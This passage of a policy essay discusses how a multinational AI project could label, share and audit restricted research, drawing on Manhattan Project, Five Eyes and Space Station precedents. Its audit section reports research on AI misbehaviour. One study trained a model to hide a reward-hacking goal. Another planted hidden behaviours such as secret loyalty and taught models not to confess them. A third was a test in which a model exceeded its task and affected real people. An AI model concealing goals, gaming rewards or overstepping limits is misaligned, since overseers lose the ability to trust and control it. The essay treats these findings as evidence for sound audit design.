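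The atomic partnership between the United States and Britain was much more guarded. In January 1943, American officials cut the exchange of information back to what Britain could use during the war. The British, whose early research had helped to convince Washington that a bomb was possible, were furious. Roosevelt and Churchill repaired the relationship with the Quebec Agreement that August, which set different rules for different kinds of work:

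- Members of a joint policy committee and their technical advisers could exchange everything.
- Scientists working on the same part of the research could exchange information fully.
- For the design and running of large plants, the partners would share only what helped to finish the bomb sooner.

This restored enough trust for British scientists to join the laboratory at Los Alamos, but it left gaps in what the Americans shared. They gave the British-Canadian laboratory in Montreal used reactor fuel to study but withheld their chemical method for extracting plutonium from it, so the Montreal team had to develop its own.

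The McMahon Act of 1946 then ended most of the exchange. Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed in 1944 that full collaboration should continue after the war, but most members of Congress didn't know this when they passed the law. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. It had to build its own reactors and plutonium works and recreate weapon designs that its scientists had helped develop at Los Alamos. The United States restored broad nuclear cooperation only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

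The Act came too late to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, because Klaus Fuchs had already passed on the design. But Fuchs had come to Los Alamos with the British team, so the Americans had some reason to worry about sharing, and his exposure in 1950 set back talks on renewing the exchange. The atomic partners were also protecting something far more dangerous than Intelsat's members were. This history therefore supports negotiating restrictions in a joint AI project, rather than sharing everything. Restrictions that the partners negotiated, as at Quebec, allowed the work to continue despite some duplication, while a restriction that one partner imposed after the others had contributed led to a second weapons programme.

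### How compartments slow research

Dividing a project into compartments, so that each team knows only its own part, limits how much one spy can take, but it also prevents useful conversations. Ninety researchers who can all talk to each other form 4,005 pairs. Splitting them into nine sealed teams of ten leaves 405, about a tenth. Most of the lost pairs would have had nothing to discuss, but nobody can know in advance which pairs would have had something useful to share.

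General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought that compartmentalizing information made people more efficient by keeping them on their own tasks. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled a case where secrecy seemed to slow the work. He supervised young technicians at Los Alamos who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what they were for, and they solved three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them about the bomb, they solved nine in three months, partly because they began inventing better procedures. This is one man's recollection, and the team was gaining experience anyway, but practice alone probably doesn't explain a ninefold increase in speed.

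Secrecy also caused a safety problem. Feynman recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge plant were storing uranium solutions without knowing that water lowers the amount of uranium needed for a chain reaction. The plant had to redesign its procedures once he was allowed to explain this.

Genetics provides better statistical evidence. Around 2001 the company Celera sold access to human genes it had sequenced before the public Human Genome Project reached them. The economist Heidi Williams found in 2013 that these genes led to roughly 20% to 30% less later research and product development than comparable genes that had always been public. Celera's restrictions lasted at most about two years for any gene, and users could buy access. Researchers outside a secret compartment can't, so a strict compartment might have a larger effect.

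AI companies have also been restricting what their researchers publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had spoken to seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reported a warning from the head of the start-up Iris.ai that the rules would hold back innovation.

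Some of the withheld work was embarrassing as well as valuable. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the company held back findings that showed its own models performing worse and others that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted significant control over what outside evaluators published because they were worried about trade secrets.

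A custodian would face the same temptation, since it could lose money and authority if a finding showed that its model was unsafe. It shouldn't be the only judge of which findings are sensitive. Members could require it to list every restricted finding by general subject, let a panel from several states review the list, and give each restriction an end date. DeepMind's six months would be a reasonable starting point for training methods, with an extension only if the panel agrees.

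Keeping discoveries about capabilities secret may also encourage a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents an economic model in which laboratories compete to reach a powerful system first. If they all publish such discoveries immediately, none can get ahead through its own research, and each takes full account of the danger its work adds. In an example with three laboratories, research effort is then less than a fifth of what it would be if only the contest for first place were removed. Delaying publication gives the laboratory that made the discovery a head start and restores part of the contest.

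This result is theoretical and depends on everyone publishing everything. It gives members some reason to share training methods with each other, since national teams inside the project would have less to gain from racing, but much less reason to publish to the world, where a rival could use the findings and reveal nothing in return.

### The cryptography findings of late 2026

AI developers had to make these decisions about real discoveries in the second half of 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so the company could publish without putting anyone's data at risk.

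The next findings were more serious. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

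The government had wanted the companies to pause their work as well as be discreet about it. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been reporting unexpectedly fast progress since the summer, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's main codebreaking agency, made the request. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies paused, but Reuters' sources said that all three had, Anthropic in October and Google in November.

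The same sources described proposed rules that would go further. According to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), the NSA was considering American security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limits on what commercial users could do, and a first look at any significant finding. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. One source said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work.

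In her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) objected to slowing the research. She supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, especially if defenders need time. But she argues that cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The cryptographer Matthew Green had made a related argument in July. He said the world is already replacing its older encryption, so this is a good time to learn which of the new schemes are weak (quoted in Willison, 2026).

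The evidence mostly supports Goldwasser. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third could too. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates concern models in general, not codebreaking, but if they are roughly right, the pause used up about two-thirds of the lead. The two companies expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. If a finding stays secret for only a few months, it might come out before slower organisations have moved.

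The NSA's fear of theft is still reasonable, because each new discovery is another secret to guard. That is a good reason to use small teams and secure machines, but a weaker one for stopping the research, since defenders would then not know what else they need to replace.

For these weaknesses, the four questions suggest splitting the finding. Few people should have the attack, because it could be very damaging and a skilled outsider might use it without its authors' help. But partners need to know which systems to replace and how urgently. American officials gave a public warning of this kind on 2 December, but the message was muddled, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Anthropic had announced a separate, impractical attack on the newer standards two days earlier, and that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell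 how serious the threat was.

In a joint project, it would be a serious problem if the host's codebreakers learned of an encryption weakness first. They could read the other members' messages until those members changed their encryption, and they would have a motive to delay the warning. The founding agreement should require the custodian to warn every member's cybersecurity agency on the same day. It should also protect researchers' access to their own findings, whatever their nationality. Otherwise, a Dutch or Korean cryptographer would have good reason to do the work at home and keep the result there.

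## Marking each document with the countries that may see it

Once a joint project judges how sensitive a finding is, everyone who handles it needs to know which members may see it. Intelligence agencies show this with releasability markings, labels that name the countries allowed to see a document. The best-known system serves the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

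The Five Eyes partnership grew out of a secret agreement of March 1946, in which Britain and the United States promised to share the foreign communications they intercepted and decoded. The other three countries joined over the next ten years. *The Five Eyes Book* (Vucetic, 2024) describes a partnership that now covers fields from codebreaking to cybersecurity. The 1946 agreement called for unrestricted exchange unless one side asked for an exception and the other agreed. Today's American labels mostly reverse that rule, because the agency that produced a report can withhold it without asking the partners.

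### What the American labels mean

The labels in the table come from the *Intelligence Community Markings System Register and Manual* (2016), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. Some details may have changed since that edition.

| Label | Who may have the information | What needs further permission |
|---|---|---|
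| NOFORN ("not releasable to foreign nationals") | Americans only | Showing it to any foreigner |
| REL TO, with country codes | The listed countries, which may keep a copy | Passing it to any other country |
| DISPLAY ONLY, with country codes | The listed countries, which may look but not keep a copy | Giving them a copy |
| RELIDO | No foreign country yet | Any foreign release, which a senior disclosure official can approve without asking the originating agency |
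| ORCON ("originator controlled") | Approved recipients | Passing it to anyone else, even at home |

A document marked "REL TO USA, AUS, GBR" can go to Australia and Britain. For every other country, the label has the same effect as NOFORN.

Agencies also reach more readers by using tearlines, parts of a report that give the substance without revealing the source or method. The name comes from paper reports, which staff could tear along a line to separate the shareable part. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive that ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still lists, sets the rules. A tearline may leave things out, but its facts and judgements must be consistent with the original report.

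### One report, from author to partner

Suppose an American analyst learns that hackers plan to attack ports in several countries, and writes three paragraphs about it:

- A warning about the attacks, marked for all of the Five Eyes.
- A description of the software flaw the hackers use, marked for the United States, Australia and Britain.
- An account of how the agency found out, marked NOFORN.

The analyst types the labels, following guidance from the head of the agency and its appointed disclosure officers, who hold the authority to release intelligence to foreigners.

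The label at the top of the page matches the strictest marking in the report, so the whole report is NOFORN. Without the last paragraph, the label would name only the countries that appear on every list, which are the United States, Australia and Britain. Canada and New Zealand could see the warning but not the document that contains it, so the analyst also puts the warning in a tearline.

A colleague who quotes the report has to copy its labels into the new document. The manual encourages anyone who holds the report legitimately to challenge a label they think is wrong. But the originating agency decides, unless it has used RELIDO to leave the decision to a disclosure official.

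Suppose a British official wants to warn the port of Rotterdam. The Netherlands isn't on the list, so Britain has to ask the American agency first. If the agency's existing tearline doesn't suit the Dutch, someone can request a new one and propose the wording. The agency should answer a routine request within seven days and an urgent one, about an imminent threat to Americans or the United States, within 24 hours. It must give a reason for refusing, and a dispute can go up to the Director of National Intelligence. But the directive sets out this procedure for American agencies, so Britain would probably need one of them to act on its behalf.

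### The habit of marking too much

ODNI's *ICD 710*, the directive behind the labels, aims to maximise sharing while protecting sources, but staff have often used the labels more restrictively. The DoD Inspector General (2016), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reviewed intelligence sharing in the campaign against Islamic State. Disclosure officials told the reviewers that many staff applied NOFORN by default. Someone then had to get permission to release the material, which delayed sharing it with coalition partners.

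The officials blamed the agencies' culture and poor training. Incentives probably matter too, since analysts may face an investigation for sharing too much but may never learn that they shared too little.

GAO's *Space Operations*, a July 2025 report by the US Congress's audit office, says that senior allied officers on exchange at a US command had to delegate tasks to junior Americans because the tasks required NOFORN information that the officers couldn't see. Intelligence agencies sometimes wanted another approval even when a document's label already named the ally. The Pentagon had issued a memo in 2022 against misusing NOFORN. All three of GAO's public recommendations on working with allies in space were still open a year after the report, according to FDD's *Space Force Is Deepening Allied Cooperation. Congress Should Track the Results* (2026).

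The habit extends to unclassified papers, which have their own labels. The DoD Inspector General's *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026) examined 40 types of sensitive document from one office. Only 12 had the required information box, and all 12 restricted who could read them. Eight of those allowed only federal employees or, in some cases, federal employees and contractors, which excluded Congress.

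None of these reviews measured how often staff apply NOFORN wrongly. That would be hard because overclassification has no accepted definition, as FAS's *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* points out. The evidence for overuse is mostly testimony from officials, but it is consistent over a decade.

The inspector general recommended making "no restriction" the default for unclassified papers, and the Pentagon agreed. A joint AI project could similarly make "all members" its default and require a written reason for anything narrower. Members might then contribute less. Officials at three American military commands told GAO that countries typically share less about their space capabilities in a large group than with a single partner.

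### Allied officers in Iraq

The worst documented failure involved allies fighting alongside the Americans. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American forces kept orders, intelligence and technical data on a secret network called SIPRNet, which was closed to most foreigners. Nautilus Institute's *SIPRNET* (2007) reproduces the journalist Bob Woodward's account of British pilots who flew American warplanes but couldn't read parts of the manuals. In the same account, British agents gave raw intelligence to an American centre that merged it with other material, and the British then couldn't see the result because it was marked NOFORN.

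Colonel Allen Roby, an American intelligence director, described the same problem at a conference. According to The Telegraph, he said the allies gave the Americans material, "we labelled it secret and then they weren't allowed to see it". The 2016 manual still has a rule that could cause this. If an American analyst reuses foreign material that has no release label, the new passage becomes NOFORN until the American agency or the country that supplied the material approves its release.

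In July 2004, after complaints from the British and Australian prime ministers, President Bush ordered that NOFORN no longer apply to British and Australian forces in combat planning, joint training and counterterrorism. According to Woodward, the Pentagon responded by starting a separate network for them, because SIPRNet held years of material it didn't want to hand over. In January 2005 a general was still questioning whether the order meant full access.

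VOA's *Australian PM* (2006) reports that John Howard, Australia's prime minister, had appealed to Bush repeatedly and confirmed that the agencies had resisted. "Even the President doesn't always get what he wants straight away," Howard told The Australian. By then, Howard had heard that the information was flowing, and the journalist Greg Sheridan wrote that Australian forces in the Middle East had direct access to American systems. But Government Executive's *NSA seeks to open classified network to allies* (2007) describes April 2007 briefing slides in which the NSA was still planning to open SIPRNet to the four partners.

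A right to information was therefore of little use while the archive mixed shareable and unshareable material. A joint AI project could avoid much of this trouble, and the much slower work of fixing an old archive, by labelling its files from the first day and giving staff from several members access to the same system.

### Sharing that narrowed in 2025 and 2026

A government can also tighten the labels for a whole subject at once. Meduza's *U.S. stops sharing intelligence on Russia–Ukraine talks with Five Eyes allies* (2025) relays a CBS News report, based on unnamed officials, that on 20 July 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, as Director of National Intelligence, made all information about the peace talks NOFORN, so it could not be shared even with the Five Eyes. The order did not cover operational military intelligence. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *US reportedly halts intelligence sharing on Russia-Ukraine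 peace talks* (2025) adds that it also limited sharing among American agencies.

Partners can withhold information too. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it considered the American strikes on them illegal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the report false.

Readers can also lose documents they were already using. According to *Pentagon cuts access to classified information amid Iran war concerns* (Lamothe and Horton, 2026), the Pentagon removed decades of classified documents from SIPRNet in September 2026 after a newspaper reported senior officers' worries about the Iran war. The removal was a response to a leak at home and wasn't aimed at allies.

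The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes allies reassessing their dependence on American intelligence and moving towards greater autonomy. Members of an AI project would probably do the same if one government could relabel shared research on its own.

### The Space Station's marking rules

The International Space Station is a closer precedent for a joint project, because its partners didn't all trust each other equally. The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European countries signed its governing agreement in January 1998. Under Article 19:

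- Each partner's space agency must hand over the technical data that both sides consider necessary for the work, unless its national law forbids this.
- Data for connecting the parts and keeping the station safe normally travel without restrictions. If safety requires detailed designs, the supplier can mark them.
- The supplier can mark data to comply with export controls, protect commercial secrets or protect classified information. For the first two, the notice limits the data to station work by the receiving agency and its contractors, unless the supplier gives written permission for more.
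- Classified data move only if both sides agree.
- A partner that leaves the project must keep protecting the data it received.

These rules are based on what a partner needs to do its job safely, which suits an AI project better than a list of trusted countries. The exception for national law is a weakness because it would have let the United States withhold data under an order like the one against Anthropic in June 2026.

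Marking also suits a space station because the station consists of separate modules. To attach its laboratory, Japan needed to know the dimensions of the hatch and the voltage of the power supply, but not the full designs of its neighbours' modules. Training a model, by contrast, combines everyone's contributions in one set of weights, and nobody can tell which weights came from a particular method.

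### The label a trained model inherits

Suppose the nine founders in MacAskill's plan train a model together. American and British researchers contribute a training method marked for their two countries. A Japanese team contributes an evaluation marked for all nine, and the developers use it to choose between versions of the model.

Under the American rule for combined documents, the model would be marked for release only to the countries on both lists, the United States and Britain. The other seven founders would lose access to the model they paid for. They include Japan, whose evaluation helped to make it and which would be in much the same position as the British were in Iraq.

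The list of countries allowed to have a model can only shrink as the project adds methods. If a model used 20 restricted methods and each had an independent 10% chance of excluding Germany, Germany would have a 12% chance (0.9^20) of being allowed to have the model. The real chances wouldn't be independent, but a single exclusion is enough to keep Germany off the list. If Germany and Japan also contributed a data recipe marked for themselves alone, no country would be on every list. This can't happen with American labels, because the United States is always on the list.

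The opposite rule would give the model to all nine members, whatever went into it. How much of the training method this reveals depends on the method and the form of access. A member that can read the weights can see a change to the network's architecture at once, but would learn much less about the order of the training data. A member with API-only access sees neither, although distillation could transfer some of the ability that the method produced. If the developers had also trained the model on the project's own research papers, a user might get it to explain the method.

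So giving the finished model the strictest label of any of its ingredients protects the secret but keeps the model from members who could otherwise use it, while ignoring those labels may expose the secret. A reasonable solution is to treat the model like a tearline, which gives readers the substance without the method. Two members would keep the training method, and all nine could query the model after testers had checked that it didn't reveal the method. Releasing readable weights would need a separate decision, because they reveal more than query access does.

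That decision should also depend on what the model can do. The American manual notes that harmless facts can become sensitive when combined. Similarly, a model built entirely from methods that all nine may see could still help design a weapon, and a label based only on those methods would not reflect this.

Originator control lets an agency refuse permission for the next use of its report, but a member can't take its method back out of a trained model. Removing the method reliably would mean retraining the model, which would cost billions of dollars. The founding agreement should therefore make each member choose beforehand whether to keep a method at home or let the project train with it. A member that let the project train with its method could no longer restrict who used the model. Some members would withhold their best methods under this rule, which would make the model worse. That still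 seems better than letting any contributor veto the others' access after they have paid.

The project also needs a rule for how to label the model's answers. American agencies have let staff leave the parts of some technical material, such as simulations, unlabeled, but staff then can't use that material as a source for new classified documents. Nobody can label a model's parts separately, so if the project applied that rule strictly, ministries couldn't use the model's answers in any classified report. It would be more practical to label each answer according to the question and the documents the user supplied.

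### Safety results without the methods

Tearlines could let members learn about dangers without receiving restricted research. Suppose testers use a secret technique to draw out deceptive behaviour, and the model deceives them in 3 of 200 trials. The project could put that result in the tearline, with advice to members not to let the model approve payments unsupervised. A finance ministry could act on this without knowing the technique.

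American agencies must generally attach a tearline to an originator-controlled report that contains threat information. A joint project could similarly require anyone who restricts a safety finding to write a version for all members. It could also copy the deadlines, including the 24-hour limit for urgent warnings.

Tearlines work less well when the finding is reassuring. If the testers found no deception in 200 trials, members would still need to know whether the trials were difficult enough to reveal it. Even with realistic trials, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. The tearline should give the number of trials, who ran them, how much access the testers had and what they didn't test. Some of those details could reveal the method, and the custodian might use that risk as an excuse to leave out embarrassing ones.

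In the American system, the originating agency approves the wording of the tearline, and the final appeal stays within the same government. Members of a joint project would need someone from another member state to compare the tearline with the full report, and a panel from several states to settle disputes.

### Recipients who ignore the label

A label works only if the recipient respects it. Klaus Fuchs had permission to see the bomb designs he gave to the Soviet Union. In 2022 and 2023 Jack Teixeira, an American air guardsman, posted secret documents in an online chat group. Some were marked NOFORN, which means they could not be shared with foreigners, including allied officers.

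Software can only partly enforce labels. A document system can hide a file from users whose country isn't listed, and American systems are supposed to reject files with faulty markings. But a reader can photograph the screen or remember the idea. A member government could also pass a restricted training method to its own national laboratory, which might then claim to have discovered it independently.

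Labels still make such cheating riskier. A recipient can't claim to be unaware of a restriction printed on every page. American analytic reports under originator control must also list their recipients, which gives investigators a starting point after a leak. If a rival begins using a training method that 40 people have seen, the project can question those 40, though the rival may have found the method independently.

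## What member auditors can learn without taking the weights

Labels and tearlines leave members dependent on what the custodian chooses to tell them about the model. An audit right would let members check those claims themselves. Their auditors could examine the weights on the custodian's premises, run their own tests and read training records, then leave with their findings but no copy of the model.

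The right to inspect the model is separate from ownership, which gives a member a say over what happens to the weights, and from use, which lets its officials use the model in their work. Auditors may need to see far more of the model than any ministry does, but only for a few weeks and only to answer questions about it. So a member with API-only access could still send auditors to inspect the weights.

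### What each level of access can answer

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors need more than the ability to send queries. Outside auditors of the leading closed models had mostly worked with little else, as far as the public knew. The table adapts the paper's levels of access.

| Access | What an auditor can do | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
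|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Run test questions and try to trick the model | Does the model refuse these requests for help with a toxin? | Would it refuse requests that nobody thought of? |
| Partial internal values | See, for example, how likely each next word was | How close did the model come to complying? | What could it do after fine-tuning? |
| Full access to weights | Trace internal computations, calculate attacks, fine-tune | What could a thief get out of the model? | Which part of the training caused a problem? |
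| Records of training | Read the code, data, methods and internal test results | Did test questions get into the training data? | How does the finished model actually behave? |

Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible queries, which is the main weakness of testing a model this way. They also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it, which matters because a thief who took the weights would have the model without the filter.

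With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, and so find failures faster than by guessing. If this method finds no failures, that is more reassuring than if guessing had found none.

Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors work through an interface that lets them run any analysis that full access to the weights would allow, but prevents them from copying the weights. This would suit a joint project very well if the interface is secure.

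*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least the ability to query the system. Queries test how the system will behave in practice, work on any design and carry less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with the view that queries alone are not enough, since a complete audit needs both queries and deeper access. But the audited party has an interest in allowing only queries. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, and members should expect a similar one from a custodian.

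### The search for a hidden objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment that compared auditors who had different access to a model. They gave the model an objective that it didn't reveal when asked, then asked four teams of researchers to investigate it.

The hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the software that rates a model's answers during training, by exploiting its errors. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 of these errors, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also began exploiting errors it had only read about, so it had apparently learned a general aim and not just a set of habits. Further training taught it to conceal the aim.

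The teams knew nothing about the objective or how the researchers had trained the model, and had up to three days. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth had only API access and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, tried adversarial prompts and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values down into recognisable concepts.

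The experiment is suggestive, but it can't show how much the weights helped. The successful teams also had the data, which contained the invented documents, and this may have helped them more. Only one team worked through the API. If access made no difference and one of four equally able teams failed by bad luck, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team. An objective that a model picked up by accident also might not leave such an obvious trace in the data.

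Anthropic then tried automated auditors. In July 2025 it reported that an AI agent had solved the same puzzle in 13% of its attempts. The success rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many investigations.

A much larger test followed in February 2026. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They made four versions for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model not to confess.

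The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and after every investigation it could make ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had | Needs access to internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | No | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that steers the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |
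| Chat, plus many prompts that supply the first words of the answer | No | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many passages of plain text for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |

The three best methods used a second AI model to write a wide variety of prompts. They don't need the weights, but they need more control over the prompt's format than an ordinary chat window allows. A member with API-only access should ask for that control.

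Tools that read or altered the model's internals raised the average success rate on some easier models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. Even the best query methods gained little on the hardest models, which had learned from such conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing.

These results weaken the case that auditors need the weights to find hidden behaviour, at least with today's tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent failed to use good evidence from some tools, so a better auditor might get more out of them. They didn't test access to the original training data, or what the models could do after fine-tuning, which requires altering the weights. Even with ten guesses and the best tools, the agent missed the behaviour in 42% of its investigations.

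### Reading rooms and remote machines

Software companies already let governments inspect secrets on site. Microsoft has centres in several countries, including Belgium and Singapore, where officials can examine its source code but can't take it away. A joint project's audit room would also need chips, because auditors would have to run the model. Keeping the weights inside should be fairly easy. Ten megabytes of notes is one 200,000th the size of a two-terabyte weights file, small enough that a reviewer could read everything that leaves.

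Auditors could also work from home by sending their tests to a protected machine at the custodian's site and receiving only the results. This would make repeated tests cheaper. The same protection could hide the questions from the custodian, preventing it from training the model to pass them. However, the physical attacks on sealed copies also work here, and the custodian owns the building while being the party under audit. Auditors should therefore write new questions for each audit and assume that the custodian has seen the old ones.

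The room also has to contain the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute told Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model's cyber safeguards were off, and the institute had deliberately left it connected to the internet, a standard practice it has since changed. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. Members' auditors would want to run similar tests, so a room without an outside connection would protect other people as well as the weights.

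### Conclusions from evidence that members can't see

The best recent examples of confidential audits come from METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that misalignment in the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's staff read an unpublished version of the report.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to do great harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the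 public evidence suggested, so anyone who had read only the public version would have been too reassured.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from the report. In November METR published a much deeper investigation of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it could show readers less of the evidence. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

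Redactions can change the impression a report gives. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, Anthropic added that the speedup might plausibly have passed a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

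METR's terms of access have varied a good deal within one year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out of a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access like an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can still require some redactions.

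| METR's work | What METR could see | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, February to March 2026 | Four developers' most capable internal models and other private information | Withdraw silently or redact its own information, but not approve the public report |
| Review of 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact the review (it did neither) |
| Assessment of 5 November | The internal report and extensive other data | Redact private information, but not hide that it had done so |
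| Six staff at Anthropic, from October | Internal tools, on company equipment | Require some redactions, but not veto publication |

If a member sees an auditor's conclusion but not the evidence, how much to believe it depends on how good the auditor is and how free it is to report bad news. Suppose a member thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a serious hidden flaw. The auditor catches 58% of such flaws, the best rate in AuditBench, and never raises false alarms. If it reports no flaw, the chance of one falls to about 4.5%. If the auditor would have kept quiet about half of the flaws it caught, the chance falls only to about 7%.

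METR has acknowledged that during the pilot, its need for good relations with the companies influenced which redactions it fought and its decision to let participants leave silently. It has also said that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. But METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. It wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the company's February report, that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion.

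Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges seems to undervalue METR's findings but is right about its authority. In a joint project, the auditors' authority would have to come from the treaty.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators too. A joint project couldn't publish everything, but each member, unlike the public, could send someone it trusts to examine the unpublished evidence. Ministers would still have to take that person's word, so a team from another state should be able to check the same material.

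### What auditors take home in their heads

An auditor can remember a training method and pass it to a national laboratory, but can't take the weights. Auditors are therefore more likely to leak the training records than the weights.

Careless remarks can also give secrets away. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models only by codenames such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers working on a model can see its answers. METR warns staff about meeting titles on room displays. It also warns them about confirming that they don't have access to a model, since that helps outsiders work out which models they can access.

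Auditors are also targets for theft. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used for public models, and in May others searched its systems for weak points and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they got nothing sensitive. A spy agency would try harder, so auditors who keep notes on several members' secrets would need protection nearly as strong as the custodian's.

Redaction reduces the leak but can defeat the audit if it hides what the training rewarded. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers at a site under inspection, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is following the treaty. A similar rule could require a custodian that blacked out a training method to answer the auditors' question another way, such as by running an experiment they design.

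Mixed-nationality teams help because several governments would have to collude to produce a false report, and colleagues may notice if one auditor collects more than the job requires. But mixed teams don't stop espionage. UN inspectors from many countries searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s, and in 1999 American newspapers revealed that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. The UN replaced the inspection body that year, and the new one employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments.

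A joint project could use both kinds of auditor. National auditors would test the model and its weights, which they can't carry away. A small joint team, employed by the project and drawn from several states, would read the full training records and answer specific questions for everyone else. Its members could agree not to work for any AI developer for a year afterwards, by which time many of the methods they saw would have lost much of their value.

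### Rights to write into the treaty

In plain words, and with numbers that the members would have to negotiate, an audit clause might read:

1. The custodian tells every member 60 days before a large training run begins, and states its purpose, size and expected end.
2. Each member chooses its own auditors, and the common budget pays them. The custodian can object to a person on security grounds, but a panel from several states decides.
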